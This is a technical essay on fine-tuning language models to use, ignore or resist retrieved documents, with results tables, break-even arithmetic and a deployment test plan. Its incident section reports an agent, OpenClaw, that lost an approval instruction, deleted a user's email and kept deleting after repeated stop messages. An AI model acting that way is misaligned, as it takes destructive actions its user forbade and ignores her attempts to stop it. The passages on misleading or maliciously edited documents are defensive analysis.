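A few training examples without context can have a large effect because the model gives their correct answers a low probability. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 with a helpful document and 0.3 without one. Four examples with documents then contribute gradients of 0.05 each, or 0.2 in total, while a single example without documents contributes 0.7, which is 78% of the combined total. Leaving out the context 10% of the time was enough in the web-address experiment, but leaving it out half the time was not enough with the artificial grammars.

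*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat et al., 2022) introduced an early method of this kind, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT). KAFT is meant to make a model prefer relevant context to its own knowledge and ignore irrelevant context. In the paper, context counts as relevant only if it entails an answer, so documents that are on topic but insufficient to answer the question count as irrelevant.

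The table shows how the question about anxiety-like symptoms could appear in one training batch. The sentences are invented, and the two that point to an answer are more explicit than those in the main experiment because KAFT requires entailment. The KAFT column assumes that the original model answers "unsure" when given only the question. The last column gives the targets for a developer who wants the model to resist false documents.

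| Condition | Text in front of the question | KAFT target | Target for resisting false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Hyperthyroidism often causes symptoms that resemble anxiety. | Hyperthyroidism (from context) | Hyperthyroidism |
| Absent | (nothing) | Unsure (empty context) | Hyperthyroidism |
| Irrelevant | Some firms copy the prices of a dominant company. | Unsure (irrelevant context) | Hyperthyroidism |
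| Insufficient | The thyroid and the adrenal glands both release hormones. | Unsure (irrelevant context) | Hyperthyroidism |
| Misleading | Addison's disease often causes symptoms that resemble anxiety. | Addison's disease (from context) | Hyperthyroidism |

When the context doesn't help, KAFT uses the original model's answer as the training target, even if that answer is wrong, because a model trained to give an answer its document doesn't contain learns to disregard documents. Li and colleagues call such examples context noise and measured their effect by testing how often models followed passages with altered facts. After ordinary fine-tuning with noisy contexts, Google's PaLM 62B followed the altered passages 15% of the time. This rose to 33% with KAFT's targets and a filter for noisy passages, and to 52% when they also dropped the dataset with the noisiest passages. None of these versions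 was trained on altered facts.

In four of the five rows, the target in the last column is an answer that the text in front of the question doesn't contain, and three of those rows include a document. A model trained on many such rows might resist false documents by ignoring all documents. If every row also used the same question, the model could memorize "hyperthyroidism", so a developer should spread the conditions over different questions.

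KAFT's training mixture contained few altered facts. About two thirds of it came from SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that adds questions the passage can't answer. According to the published sampling weights, 43% of those examples had relevant context, 31% had irrelevant or insufficient context, 21% had none, and 5% had a passage with an altered answer.

After KAFT, PaLM 540B followed altered passages 24 times as often as after noisy fine-tuning. When a passage was on topic but lacked the answer, the model was six times as good at not taking an answer from it as after noisy fine-tuning, and 1.6 times as good as before any fine-tuning. Accuracy with ordinary passages stayed about the same, whereas counterfactual examples lowered SQuAD scores in the instruction-tuning experiments. In ablations, sampling fewer altered passages mainly hurt the ability to follow context, and sampling fewer irrelevant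 passages mainly hurt the ability to ignore irrelevant context.

KAFT needs a new dataset for each model because the targets include that model's own answers. It also makes misleading context more harmful by design. When a passage falsely placed David Gilmour and Roger Waters in The Rolling Stones, the KAFT model answered "The Rolling Stones", while the comparison models answered "Pink Floyd". For absent context, Li and colleagues checked only that the models had not memorized the false answers. Without context, PaLM 540B gave those answers 0.6% of the time before training and 0.7% after.

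DisentQA (Neeman and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to give two answers, one from the context and one from memory, so the user can see when the two disagree. RetRobust (Yoran and colleagues, 2024) pairs each question with a randomly chosen high-ranked, low-ranked or unrelated passage, and trains the model to give the right answer in every case. RAFT (2024) adds passages to the training examples that look relevant but don't help answer the question.

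### Whether stronger models need elaborate mixtures

Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, compared RetRobust with simpler ways of choosing training documents. They also tested a method called IRM, which computes the loss separately for each kind of document and adds a penalty when the losses differ:

loss = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ + β · variance(R₁, …, Rₘ)

Here Rᵢ is the loss with the i-th kind of document, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At test time, every model received the top five search results. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent, averaged over four question-answering datasets.

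| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.2 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| Only questions with an answer-bearing passage | 35.6 | 41.4 | 36.2 | 38.4 |
| Answer-bearing passage where available | 39.3 | 46.0 | 38.7 | 40.8 |
| Top search result | 41.7 | 49.2 | 39.3 | 41.2 |
| Random search result | 41.1 | 48.3 | 39.4 | 40.7 |
| Passage from another question's results | 39.8 | 45.9 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
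| RetRobust | 40.7 | 47.8 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| IRM | 46.7 | 46.9 | 37.7 | 40.6 |

IRM beat every other method by at least 5 points on Llama 2 but was 2.3 points behind training with the top search result on Llama 3. Ding and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less elaborate training. This is reasonable advice for ordinary search results, since using the top result takes little effort and came within a point of the best method on every model except Llama 2. But the trend depends mostly on the two Llama models. The gap between the best and worst kinds of training was only 3.8 points on the older Qwen model and 2.9 on the newer one.

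The untuned Llama 2 scored 2.2%, but its word-overlap score was 14.1, so the low score is probably due more to the format of its answers than to a lack of knowledge. Much of the gain from any fine-tuning could therefore come from learning to answer briefly.

Ding and colleagues also report that random search results become better training documents than answer-bearing passages as models grow, but the difference is small and inconsistent. Llama 3 70B's exact-match accuracy was about a point higher with answer-bearing passages on both datasets they tested at that size. The "random" results came from the top 20 for the question, so some contained the answer.

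In two later comparisons, models trained with RetRobust did no better than the same models without it. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracy of 56.1% for Llama 2 13B with RetRobust and 59.9% without it. In *SCoNE* (Kim and Park, 2026), RetRobust barely changed the score of Llama 3 8B and lowered that of Qwen2.5 7B by 1.1 points. *SCoNE* counts an answer as correct if it contains the right string, which favors long answers, so part of the difference may come from scoring.

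All of these comparisons used prompts with search results, so they don't show whether a mixture preserves accuracy on questions without context, where mixing should help most directly. The best evidence on misleading context comes from the false-theory prompts described earlier. Qwen3-8B did better on them when its training included rules that didn't apply.

### Withdrawing context during training

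A developer can also start with full context and remove it gradually. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) applied this to an artificial task whose rules came from five "phrasebooks" included in the prompt. At each training step, some rules were randomly left out, either from all five phrasebooks or from one chosen at random, so the model had to supply them from its weights. The share of missing rules stayed constant with fixed dropout and changed during training with annealing dropout. The training sets contained 10,000 to 1 million examples, each used once.

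The dropout rate determines which conditions the model practices. Suppose an answer needs one rule from each of the five phrasebooks, and training drops each rule independently:

| Share of rules dropped | All five present | Some missing | All five missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32.8% | 67.2% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 93.8% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 41.0% | 59.0% |

A fixed drop rate of 20% gives the model almost no practice with absent context, and a fixed rate of 90% gives it almost none with complete context. Raising the rate during training gives it practice with both, but at different times, so the model could lose some skill with complete context by the end. Likewise, if training independently drops each of eight retrieved documents with a probability of 20%, it removes all eight only about once in 400,000 examples. Developers who want the model to answer questions without documents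 should sometimes remove all of them together.

Withdrawing context can teach a model facts only if those facts recur across training examples. The phrasebook task uses the same rules in many examples, so the model can learn a rule while it is in the context and recall it later when it isn't. A fact about the thyroid may appear only once in a set of exam questions, in which case removing the document that contains it would mostly teach the general skill of answering without context.

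The web-address experiment is the best evidence that withdrawing context during training restores a model's accuracy without it, but how much training this would take after a model has been trained on helpful documents is unknown. Withdrawing context also doesn't train a model to handle false documents, because the model only ever sees correct rules or no rules.

### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model without context to behave as it would with context. A teacher reads the context c and the question q, while a student reads only q. The teacher is often the same model as the student. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, give a standard form of the objective. Leaving out a temperature setting, it is

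loss = (1/N) · Σₜ KL( P(· | c, q, a₁…aₜ₋₁) ‖ P(· | q, a₁…aₜ₋₁) )

where a₁, …, a_N are the tokens of the answer. The first distribution is the teacher's and the second the student's. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

This objective avoids the weak gradient that comes with informative context, because the document improves the target instead of making the student's task easier. If the teacher gives hyperthyroidism a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.3, the gradient on the student's score for that option has size 0.65. Ordinary training with the document in the input would give a gradient of size 0.05.

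The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. If a false document leads the teacher to favor a diagnosis of Addison's disease, distillation stores that answer in the student's weights, and replacing the document later won't remove it.

Zhong and colleagues train a second network to generate a LoRA update from a document, which avoids a separate training run for each document. With this update, the model answered questions about the document much better than it did with no access to the document, but not as well as when it read the document directly. The method puts one known document into the weights, so it doesn't prepare a model for new questions whose documents are never provided.

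### When the context comes back

A model distilled to work without a context can do worse when that context is supplied again. Wang, Chen and colleagues call this context-induced degradation in *When Context Returns* (2026). They studied on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on answers it writes itself and the teacher, which can see the context, assigns probabilities to each token. The loss compares the student's distribution without the context to the teacher's distribution with it, so it doesn't constrain how the student behaves when given the context.

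Wang and colleagues used 14 settings, which covered medical questions, detecting harmful content, two text-based games and math. The context was a fixed instruction, such as a system prompt or general advice on playing the game. After distillation, they tested each student with and without the context and calculated the harm rate, the share of its correct answers without the context that became wrong when they added the context.

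In 8 of the 14 settings, the returned context lowered accuracy and had a high harm rate. To prevent this, they added a consistency penalty:

β · KL( student without context ‖ student with context )

Each update treats the distribution without context as fixed, so the penalty changes only the student's output with context. The penalty requires one additional pass through the model per training step. The table gives accuracy, or the share of games won, in percent.

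| Setting | Model | Without context | With context | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B | Untuned | 60.0 | 73.2 | |
| Medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B | Distilled | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 |
| Medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B | Distilled with penalty | 74.7 | 75.3 | 1.6 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B teaching Qwen3-1.7B | Untuned | 27.3 | 27.3 | |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B teaching Qwen3-1.7B | Distilled | 51.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 |
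| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B teaching Qwen3-1.7B | Distilled with penalty | 52.6 | 53.6 | 2.4 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B teaching Qwen3-1.7B | Untuned | 0.0 | 10.9 | |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B teaching Qwen3-1.7B | Distilled | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B teaching Qwen3-1.7B | Distilled with penalty | 74.5 | 70.1 | 13.3 |

The penalty reduced the harm rate in 12 of the 14 settings, and by an average of 7.2 points across all 14. The two exceptions were the FrozenLake setting in the table and math with Qwen3-8B, where the rate rose from 7.1% to 7.5%. In both, the context still helped the distilled student, so the penalty removed some of that benefit by pulling the student's answers toward those it gave without context.

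A small penalty also limits how much accuracy can change. Pinsker's inequality implies that restoring the context can change the probability of a correct answer by at most the square root of half the divergence. If the divergence over a whole response is 0.02, accuracy can change by at most 10 percentage points.

Harm rates are harder to interpret for the games and math than for the other tasks, because the students' answers were randomly sampled. A model that solves a problem in 80% of its attempts will fail a second attempt 20% of the time, even if its input stays the same. In math with Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy after distillation was 61.7% without context and 61.6% with it, yet the harm rate was 15.9%, most of which is probably due to chance. The medical and harmful-content tests had no random sampling, so their harm rates reflect real changes in the answers. Each of the 14 settings used a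 single training run.

The penalty also doesn't fully restore the original model's use of context. In 8 of the 14 settings, the student trained with the penalty still scored lower with context than the untuned model, usually by a point or two. A developer who can always supply the context may therefore do better without distillation.

Training the student to match the teacher both with and without context worked less well in the one setting where Wang and colleagues tried it. Accuracy with context fell to about 66% early in training, then recovered. They suggest that the student's distributions with and without context can each be close to the teacher's but still far from each other.

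The results may not carry over to retrieved documents. A student that has learned a fixed instruction can safely ignore it when it appears again. But a new document may contain the answer, and a model trained to respond as if the document weren't there would not use that information. In one additional test, which used examples retrieved for each chemistry question as context, the penalty reduced the harm rate only from 10.8% to 9.3%. Wang and colleagues did not test false context.

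A related failure occurred in models that learned from documents without distillation. In *ORDER*, Sathi and Tiwari (2026) invented a world with its own physical rules and trained small models on a description of it. They then fine-tuned the models on 424 requests paired with robot plans that a program can execute. Without retrieval, several versions of Llama 3.1 8B wrote valid plans for all 82 test scenes. When the prompt also contained retrieved text about the rules, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B wrote no valid plans.

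The model had switched to writing an analysis in prose, as in the first stage of its training, so the failure was in the form of the output and doesn't show that the model lost any knowledge. Sathi and Tiwari recovered valid plans by splitting the task into two calls. In the first, the model read at most 800 tokens of retrieved text and listed the objects in order. In the second, it wrote the plan from that list, starting from a fixed opening line. All the plans were valid, but they put 79.8% of object pairs in the right order, compared with 84.8% for the best version without retrieval. Including retrieved text in some of the 424 examples might have been a simpler way to prevent the problem.

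### Changing selected neurons

The attention-only and feed-forward-only experiments showed that the choice of weights to update affects how much a model trusts its documents. Two methods from 2026 make a finer choice and select individual neurons, the units in the feed-forward layers. Both give each neuron a score:

score = (activation with documents − activation without) × average effect of the activation on the answer's probability

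If a neuron's activation rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when the documents are added, and the average effect is 0.1, its score is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The neuron's response to the documents accounts for about 5 percentage points of the answer's probability.

Lee and colleagues used about 400 questions to find 100 neurons that respond mainly to relevant documents, 100 that respond mainly to irrelevant ones and 30 that respond to both. Their method, NeuRIT, first updates only the neurons for irrelevant documents, teaching the model to output nothing when the documents are useless. In a second stage, it updates all three groups, along with the three layers that contain the most neurons responding to irrelevant documents or to both kinds. The training target in this stage is a summary, written by GPT-4.1 mini, of the useful information in a mixed set of documents.

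Kim and Park's method, SCoNE, changes a model's weights without training. It uses 100 questions to find five neurons, out of 458,752 in Llama 3 8B, whose scores are high and vary a lot between questions. It then multiplies those neurons' weights by 7.

Both papers split their test questions by whether any retrieved document contained the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3 8B.

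| Method and dataset | Answer in documents, before | After | Answer not in documents, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRIT, Natural Questions | 79.2 | 86.7 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| NeuRIT, HotpotQA | 73.2 | 81.8 | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| NeuRIT, SciQ | 71.1 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| SCoNE, Natural Questions | 78.0 | 82.0 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| SCoNE, HotpotQA | 72.8 | 79.5 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| SCoNE, SciQ | 73.6 | 78.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

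Both methods made the model better at using good documents without making it worse when the answer was missing, apart from a small drop for SCoNE on SciQ. The two papers' scores for missing answers aren't comparable. The same unmodified model scored 20.4% on Natural Questions in one paper and 4.4% in the other, so the papers must have divided or scored the questions differently.

NeuRIT's ablations suggest that updating individual neurons matters little. On five datasets, the full method averaged 68.5%. Without the neuron updates in the second stage, it averaged 68.2%, and without the layer updates, 61.8%. Choosing the three layers from randomly selected neurons gave 63.7%, so the choice of layers matters. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, NeuRIT chose layers 29 to 31. A developer might get most of the gain by tuning those layers directly.

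The first stage alone lowered the average from the unmodified model's 62.1% to 61.2%, probably because the model learned not to answer even when some documents were useful.

SCoNE needs few resources, but its selection rule is hard to justify. It measures variation by comparing each neuron's score with its average over the previous three questions, so the result depends on the order of the questions. Ordinary measures of variation, which ignore order, gave 63.5–64.6% on Natural Questions, compared with SCoNE's 66.4%. There is no obvious reason for the order to matter, so some of this advantage may be luck. SCoNE also raised the average over seven datasets by only about 1 point in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with nearly 4 in Llama 3 8B.

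Neither paper's main tests cover questions without context or false documents. Making a model follow documents more closely could also make it more likely to follow false ones. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) aims to make models follow documents more closely. Its method, ProbeRAG, trains a small classifier to detect from the model's internal activations when a statement contradicts the model's stored knowledge, then fine-tunes the model to attend more to such statements. On one set of questions with altered facts, this raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave the altered answer from 49.0% to 91.7%.

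That is an improvement if the passages are updates and a serious weakness if they are errors. The classifier may still be useful for resisting false documents, because a model can detect a conflict without choosing a side. When the classifier detects one, a system could warn the user or look for a second source.

### Results by test condition

The table compares each method with the baseline named in the cell, and a blank cell means there is no separate result for that condition. It leaves out the methods in *Revisiting Robust RAG* because their tests mixed supporting and insufficient documents. For distillation, "supporting" means the prompt again included the training context.

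| Method | Supporting | Absent | Irrelevant | Insufficient | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAFT, PaLM 540B, against noisy fine-tuning | About the same | | | 6 times as good at not taking an answer from the passage | Follows false passages 24 times as often |
| Training with inapplicable rules, Qwen3-8B, against training without them | | | | | True answers 28.9%, up from 15.1% |
| Final phase without web addresses, against addresses throughout | | Benchmark average 56.7, up from 50.3 | | | |
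| On-policy distillation, against the untuned model | Worse in 10 of 14 settings | Better in 11 of 14 settings | | | |
| Distillation with consistency penalty, against distillation alone | Better in 10 of 14 settings | Better in 12 of 14 settings | | | |
| NeuRIT, Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, against the unmodified model | 86.7%, up from 79.2% | | | 25.8%, up from 20.4% | |
| SCoNE, Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, against the unmodified model | 82.0%, up from 78.0% | | | 6.8%, up from 4.4% | |

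## Choosing and testing a model for deployment

No training method does best in every condition, so an operator needs to know how often each condition occurs in the application. Even with a good document collection, the model may not receive supporting context, because common features of current products shorten, delay or remove text before it reaches the model.

### How context goes missing in use

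A model often reads only part of a long document. If a user uploads a document of more than 110,000 tokens to ChatGPT Enterprise, the model reads the first 110,000 and can only search the rest, according to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*. GPT-series models run a single search per prompt, so an answer that depends on several clauses near the end of a long contract may miss some of them. OpenAI says these limits can change without notice.

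Long conversations can also lose text. By default, OpenAI's API returns an error when the input exceeds the context window. An operator can instead choose automatic truncation, which drops items from the beginning of the conversation, where users often put their instructions. Another option is compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a custom summarization prompt when the default summary omits something needed later. Its *Context editing* page describes rules for clearing old tool results and earlier reasoning.

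Retrieved text can be out of date. AWS's *Modify a data source for your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base* explains that an operator who adds, changes or removes a file has to sync the data source before the search index reflects the change. Until then, the model can receive a policy that no longer applies. Syncing doesn't check whether an edit is right, so mistakes in the edited files also enter the index.

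Access settings can hide an up-to-date document. Administrators can keep a SharePoint site out of company-wide search and Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that overusing this setting leads to inaccurate or incomplete results. On sites with more than 500,000 items, a change can take more than a week to apply. Users can still find files they own or recently used, so a tester who has just opened a document may get a better answer than most colleagues would.

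| Cause | Likely condition | What a program can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Search returns nothing | Absent | The missing documents |
| Truncation | Insufficient | That it cut text, but not whether the text mattered |
| Summarized history | Insufficient | That a summary replaced the original, but not what the summary lacks |
| Hidden files | Absent or insufficient | The access filter, if the operator logs it |
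| Outdated index | Misleading | A file that is newer than its indexed copy |
| Mistaken or malicious edit | Misleading | Often nothing, unless another source disagrees |

In February 2026, a software agent called OpenClaw reportedly lost an instruction this way. Its user was Summer Yue, whom the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* identifies as an AI alignment director at Meta. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the agent lost the instruction during compaction and began deleting her email. OpenClaw's earlier documentation, Clawdbot's *Context Window & Compaction*, lists automatic compaction as the default. The lost instruction may explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued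 after she sent three messages telling the agent to stop.

A month later, a bug removed context from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn. The model kept editing code with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users reported that it was forgetful and repeated itself. The bug had passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and the company's evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, 15 days after releasing the change.

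These incidents show how systems lose context, but they are not evidence that context training caused the harm. Nobody compared the models with versions trained without context, and any model can fail when an instruction it needs is missing.

### The break-even point

The main experiment's averages allow a simple calculation of when context training pays. At 14B, Uzunoglu and colleagues found that it gained 3.2 points with supporting context over fine-tuning on questions alone, but lost 5.7 points without context and 14.9 with misleading context. Let s, a and m be the shares of questions that arrive with supporting, absent and misleading context, adding up to 1. The net change in accuracy, in points, is

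3.2s − 5.7a − 14.9m

If no context is misleading, this is positive when s is above 5.7/(3.2 + 5.7), or about 64%. If every question comes with documents, m has to stay below 3.2/(3.2 + 14.9), the 18% limit mentioned earlier. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model | Supporting | Absent | Misleading | Supporting share needed if none is misleading | Highest misleading share if none is absent |
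|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | +24.1 | −9.1 | −18.0 | 27% | 57% |
| 1.7B | +11.3 | −3.8 | −14.5 | 25% | 44% |
| 4B | +6.5 | −6.7 | −17.7 | 51% | 27% |
| 8B | +6.2 | −1.7 | −16.2 | 22% | 28% |
| 14B | +3.2 | −5.7 | −14.9 | 64% | 18% |

Most applications have both problems. Substituting s = 1 − a − m shows that context training pays at 14B when

8.9a + 18.1m < 3.2

If 10% of questions arrive without context, up to about 13% can arrive with misleading context. That limit falls to about 8% if 20% of questions arrive without context, and to about 3% if 30% do.

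Whether context training is the better choice also depends on the alternative, since it can be better than no fine-tuning and still worse than fine-tuning on questions alone. Compared with the untuned 14B model, context training gained 4.4 points with supporting context but lost 5.1 points without context and 8.4 points with misleading context. The two models would therefore score the same overall if 54% of questions had supporting context and the rest had none, or if 34% had misleading context and the rest had supporting context.

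The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If each additional error under misleading context does five times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 18% limit falls to 3.2/(3.2 + 5 × 14.9), or about 4%. For a system that recommends drug doses, this adjustment could matter more than the accuracy figures.

An operator shouldn't use these thresholds for another system, because small errors in the measured differences can change them a lot. The 8B row suggests this, since a small loss without context gives a much lower threshold there than at 4B or 14B. If one of the two fine-tuned 14B models was right and the other wrong on 10% of about 615 questions with supporting context, the gain of 3.2 points would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. That error alone would put the 64% threshold anywhere between 50% and 89%.

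The experiment also differed from real searches, which may return one bad document among several good ones. In the experiment, either all eight test documents supported the right answer or all eight steered the model toward a wrong one. The calculation also assumes that questions are equally hard in every condition, but searches probably fail more often on obscure questions, which a model is also less likely to answer from its weights. Fine-tuning on questions alone might therefore help less on the questions that arrive without documents.

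### What routing can do

A program can check whether a search returned any documents, so a system can use different models for questions with and without them. With LoRA, it can keep one copy of the original weights and two adapters, one trained with documents and one trained on questions alone, and switch to the second when the search returns nothing. The adapters have to stay separate, which makes the system somewhat slower than if one were merged into the weights.

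Suppose 60% of questions arrive with supporting context, 30% with none and 10% with misleading context. Using the context-trained 14B model for every question would lower accuracy by 1.3 points compared with the model trained on questions alone. Switching to the question-only adapter when context is absent would instead raise accuracy by 0.4 points over that model. Switching improves accuracy as long as less than 18% of the questions that come with documents have misleading ones.

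A developer using the 14B model may not need a second adapter, because without context the untuned model scored less than a point below the model trained on questions alone. At 0.6B, however, switching to the untuned model would recover almost none of the 9.1 points lost, while the adapter trained on questions alone would recover all of them.

Checking for empty input misses most of the failures in the table of causes. After compaction, the model still has a summary, and during the Claude Code bug it still had the most recent block of reasoning. Software that shortens the context should therefore record that it did so. If a task can't tolerate missing text, an error is better than automatic truncation because the operator can respond to it.

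Checking whether documents are present also doesn't remove the loss from misleading context. But an operator usually knows which collection a document came from, so the system could use the context-trained adapter for a controlled internal database and the adapter trained on questions alone for web pages, while still supplying the pages. At 14B, using the question-only adapter lowers the score by 3.2 points when the pages are right and raises it by 14.9 points when they are misleading. The system doesn't need to detect false pages to get this benefit, but even the better adapter scored only 43.4% with misleading documents.

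### A test with all five conditions

To choose between models, an operator can run the following test on questions from the application:

1. Collect questions with known answers that were not in the training data.
2. Prepare five versions of each, with supporting, absent, irrelevant, insufficient and misleading context.
3. Run every version through the untuned model, the context-trained model and, if possible, a model fine-tuned on the same questions without documents.
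4. Record whether each answer is right, wrong or an abstention. For misleading context, also record whether a wrong answer is the one the documents support.
5. Compare the models question by question within each condition.
6. Weight the five differences by how often each condition occurs in logged traffic.

As in the main experiment, comparing the fine-tuned model with the untuned model shows whether fine-tuning damaged an existing ability, and comparing it with the model trained without documents shows how much of the change comes from the documents.

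The test should use the same software as the product, including its search, truncation and summaries. Some sessions should be long or resumed after a break. At Anthropic, two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from staff who tried to reproduce it. One of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in tests of the public version.

The operator should also save the exact input the model received. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, found that test runs meant to add speech transcripts to questions about surveillance and violent footage had added no text. When the transcripts were included, they lowered accuracy on one dataset by 10.0 points if placed after the question and made no difference if placed before it. A test can therefore produce the wrong result if its prompt layout differs from the product's, even when the documents are the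 same.

Counting abstentions as errors hides how often a model gives wrong answers. Two models might each answer 60% of questions correctly, but one gets the remaining 40% wrong, while the other gets 10% wrong and abstains on 30%. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, and an abstention does neither, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80%. An operator can set this ratio of harm to benefit before the test and use it to score all the models.

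### How many questions the test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the difference between two models' scores on each question. This works better than comparing their averages because both models tend to find the same questions hard. Let p be the share of questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, and n the number of questions. When the difference in accuracy is small, its standard error is approximately √(p/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level,

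n ≈ 7.85p/d²

For a drop of five points, d is 0.05:

| Questions that only one model answers correctly | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 310 |
| 20% | about 630 |
| 30% | about 940 |

About 630 questions is a reasonable starting point, and a pilot with 100 questions would give a first estimate of p. If each model were tested on separate questions, each would need about 1,500 at accuracies near 60%. By the same formula, the roughly 615 questions in the main experiment were just enough to detect a five-point drop if p was 20%, while the 150 questions in a single subject could be used to reliably detect only drops of at least about ten points.

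Small tests can get the direction of an effect wrong. When Lin repeatedly drew 200 questions from a set of 900, 35.8% of the draws reversed the sign of a small effect measured on the full set. With 200 questions, Lin's comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 to 10.4 points.

Several things raise the number of questions needed. Testing for a drop in five conditions gives five chances of a false alarm. Dividing the significance level by five, a simple correction for this, raises the requirement at p = 20% from 630 questions to about 930. The five versions of one question also don't count as five independent questions, nor do several questions about the same document, since a model that misreads it may get all of them wrong. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that accounting for shared passages made the standard error three times as large.

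Random variation in the answers is easier to reduce. If the product samples its answers randomly, the operator can ask each question several times and average the scores. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question four times halves the variance. Miller advises against making the answers less random just for the test, because this can change the model's average score.

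A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a model is safe to deploy. If the estimated change is −2 points with a margin of error of 4, a five-point drop is still possible. To rule it out, the whole confidence interval has to be above −5.

Every condition should get the same number of test questions, even if it is rare in use. The weights come from a separate random sample of logged requests. A program can count the requests without documents, and a second model can roughly estimate how many had insufficient context, but finding misleading documents usually requires people who know the right answers. If reviewers find misleading context in 20 of 400 requests, the share is 5%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The operator should repeat the sampling after a major change to the collection or the search system, since either can change the weights even if the model stays the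 same.

### When dependence on context is acceptable

Dependence on context does little harm when the answer is supposed to come from a supplied record. If a property manager asks how much notice a particular lease requires, a model's general knowledge of leases can only produce a plausible guess. OpenAI's sample instructions for document questions restrict the model to the document and have it reply "No information found" if the answer isn't there. In such a system, the model should abstain when context is absent, and its accuracy without documents hardly matters.

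The model still has to abstain reliably, and context training doesn't ensure that. Mistral 7B stopped abstaining altogether after Joren and colleagues fine-tuned it with documents. For a records system, the test should therefore measure how often the model answers without enough context. If a record is wrong, the model should still report it faithfully, and the operator needs a way to correct the record.

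Dependence on context is harder to accept in a general assistant, which gets many questions without documents, and in a system whose sources outsiders can edit. It can also be a problem where context is almost always available. If retrieval fails for one day a month, only about 3% of questions arrive without context, which is well within the 14B limit when nothing is misleading, but those questions all arrive on the same day. A hospital that relies on the system needs to get an acceptable result that day, either by switching models or by telling staff that the records are unavailable.

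Agents that can delete files or send money need protection that doesn't depend on context. Truncation or a poor summary can remove an instruction to wait for approval from the conversation. A separate program can require the user's approval before it carries out any deletion, even if the model has lost the instruction.
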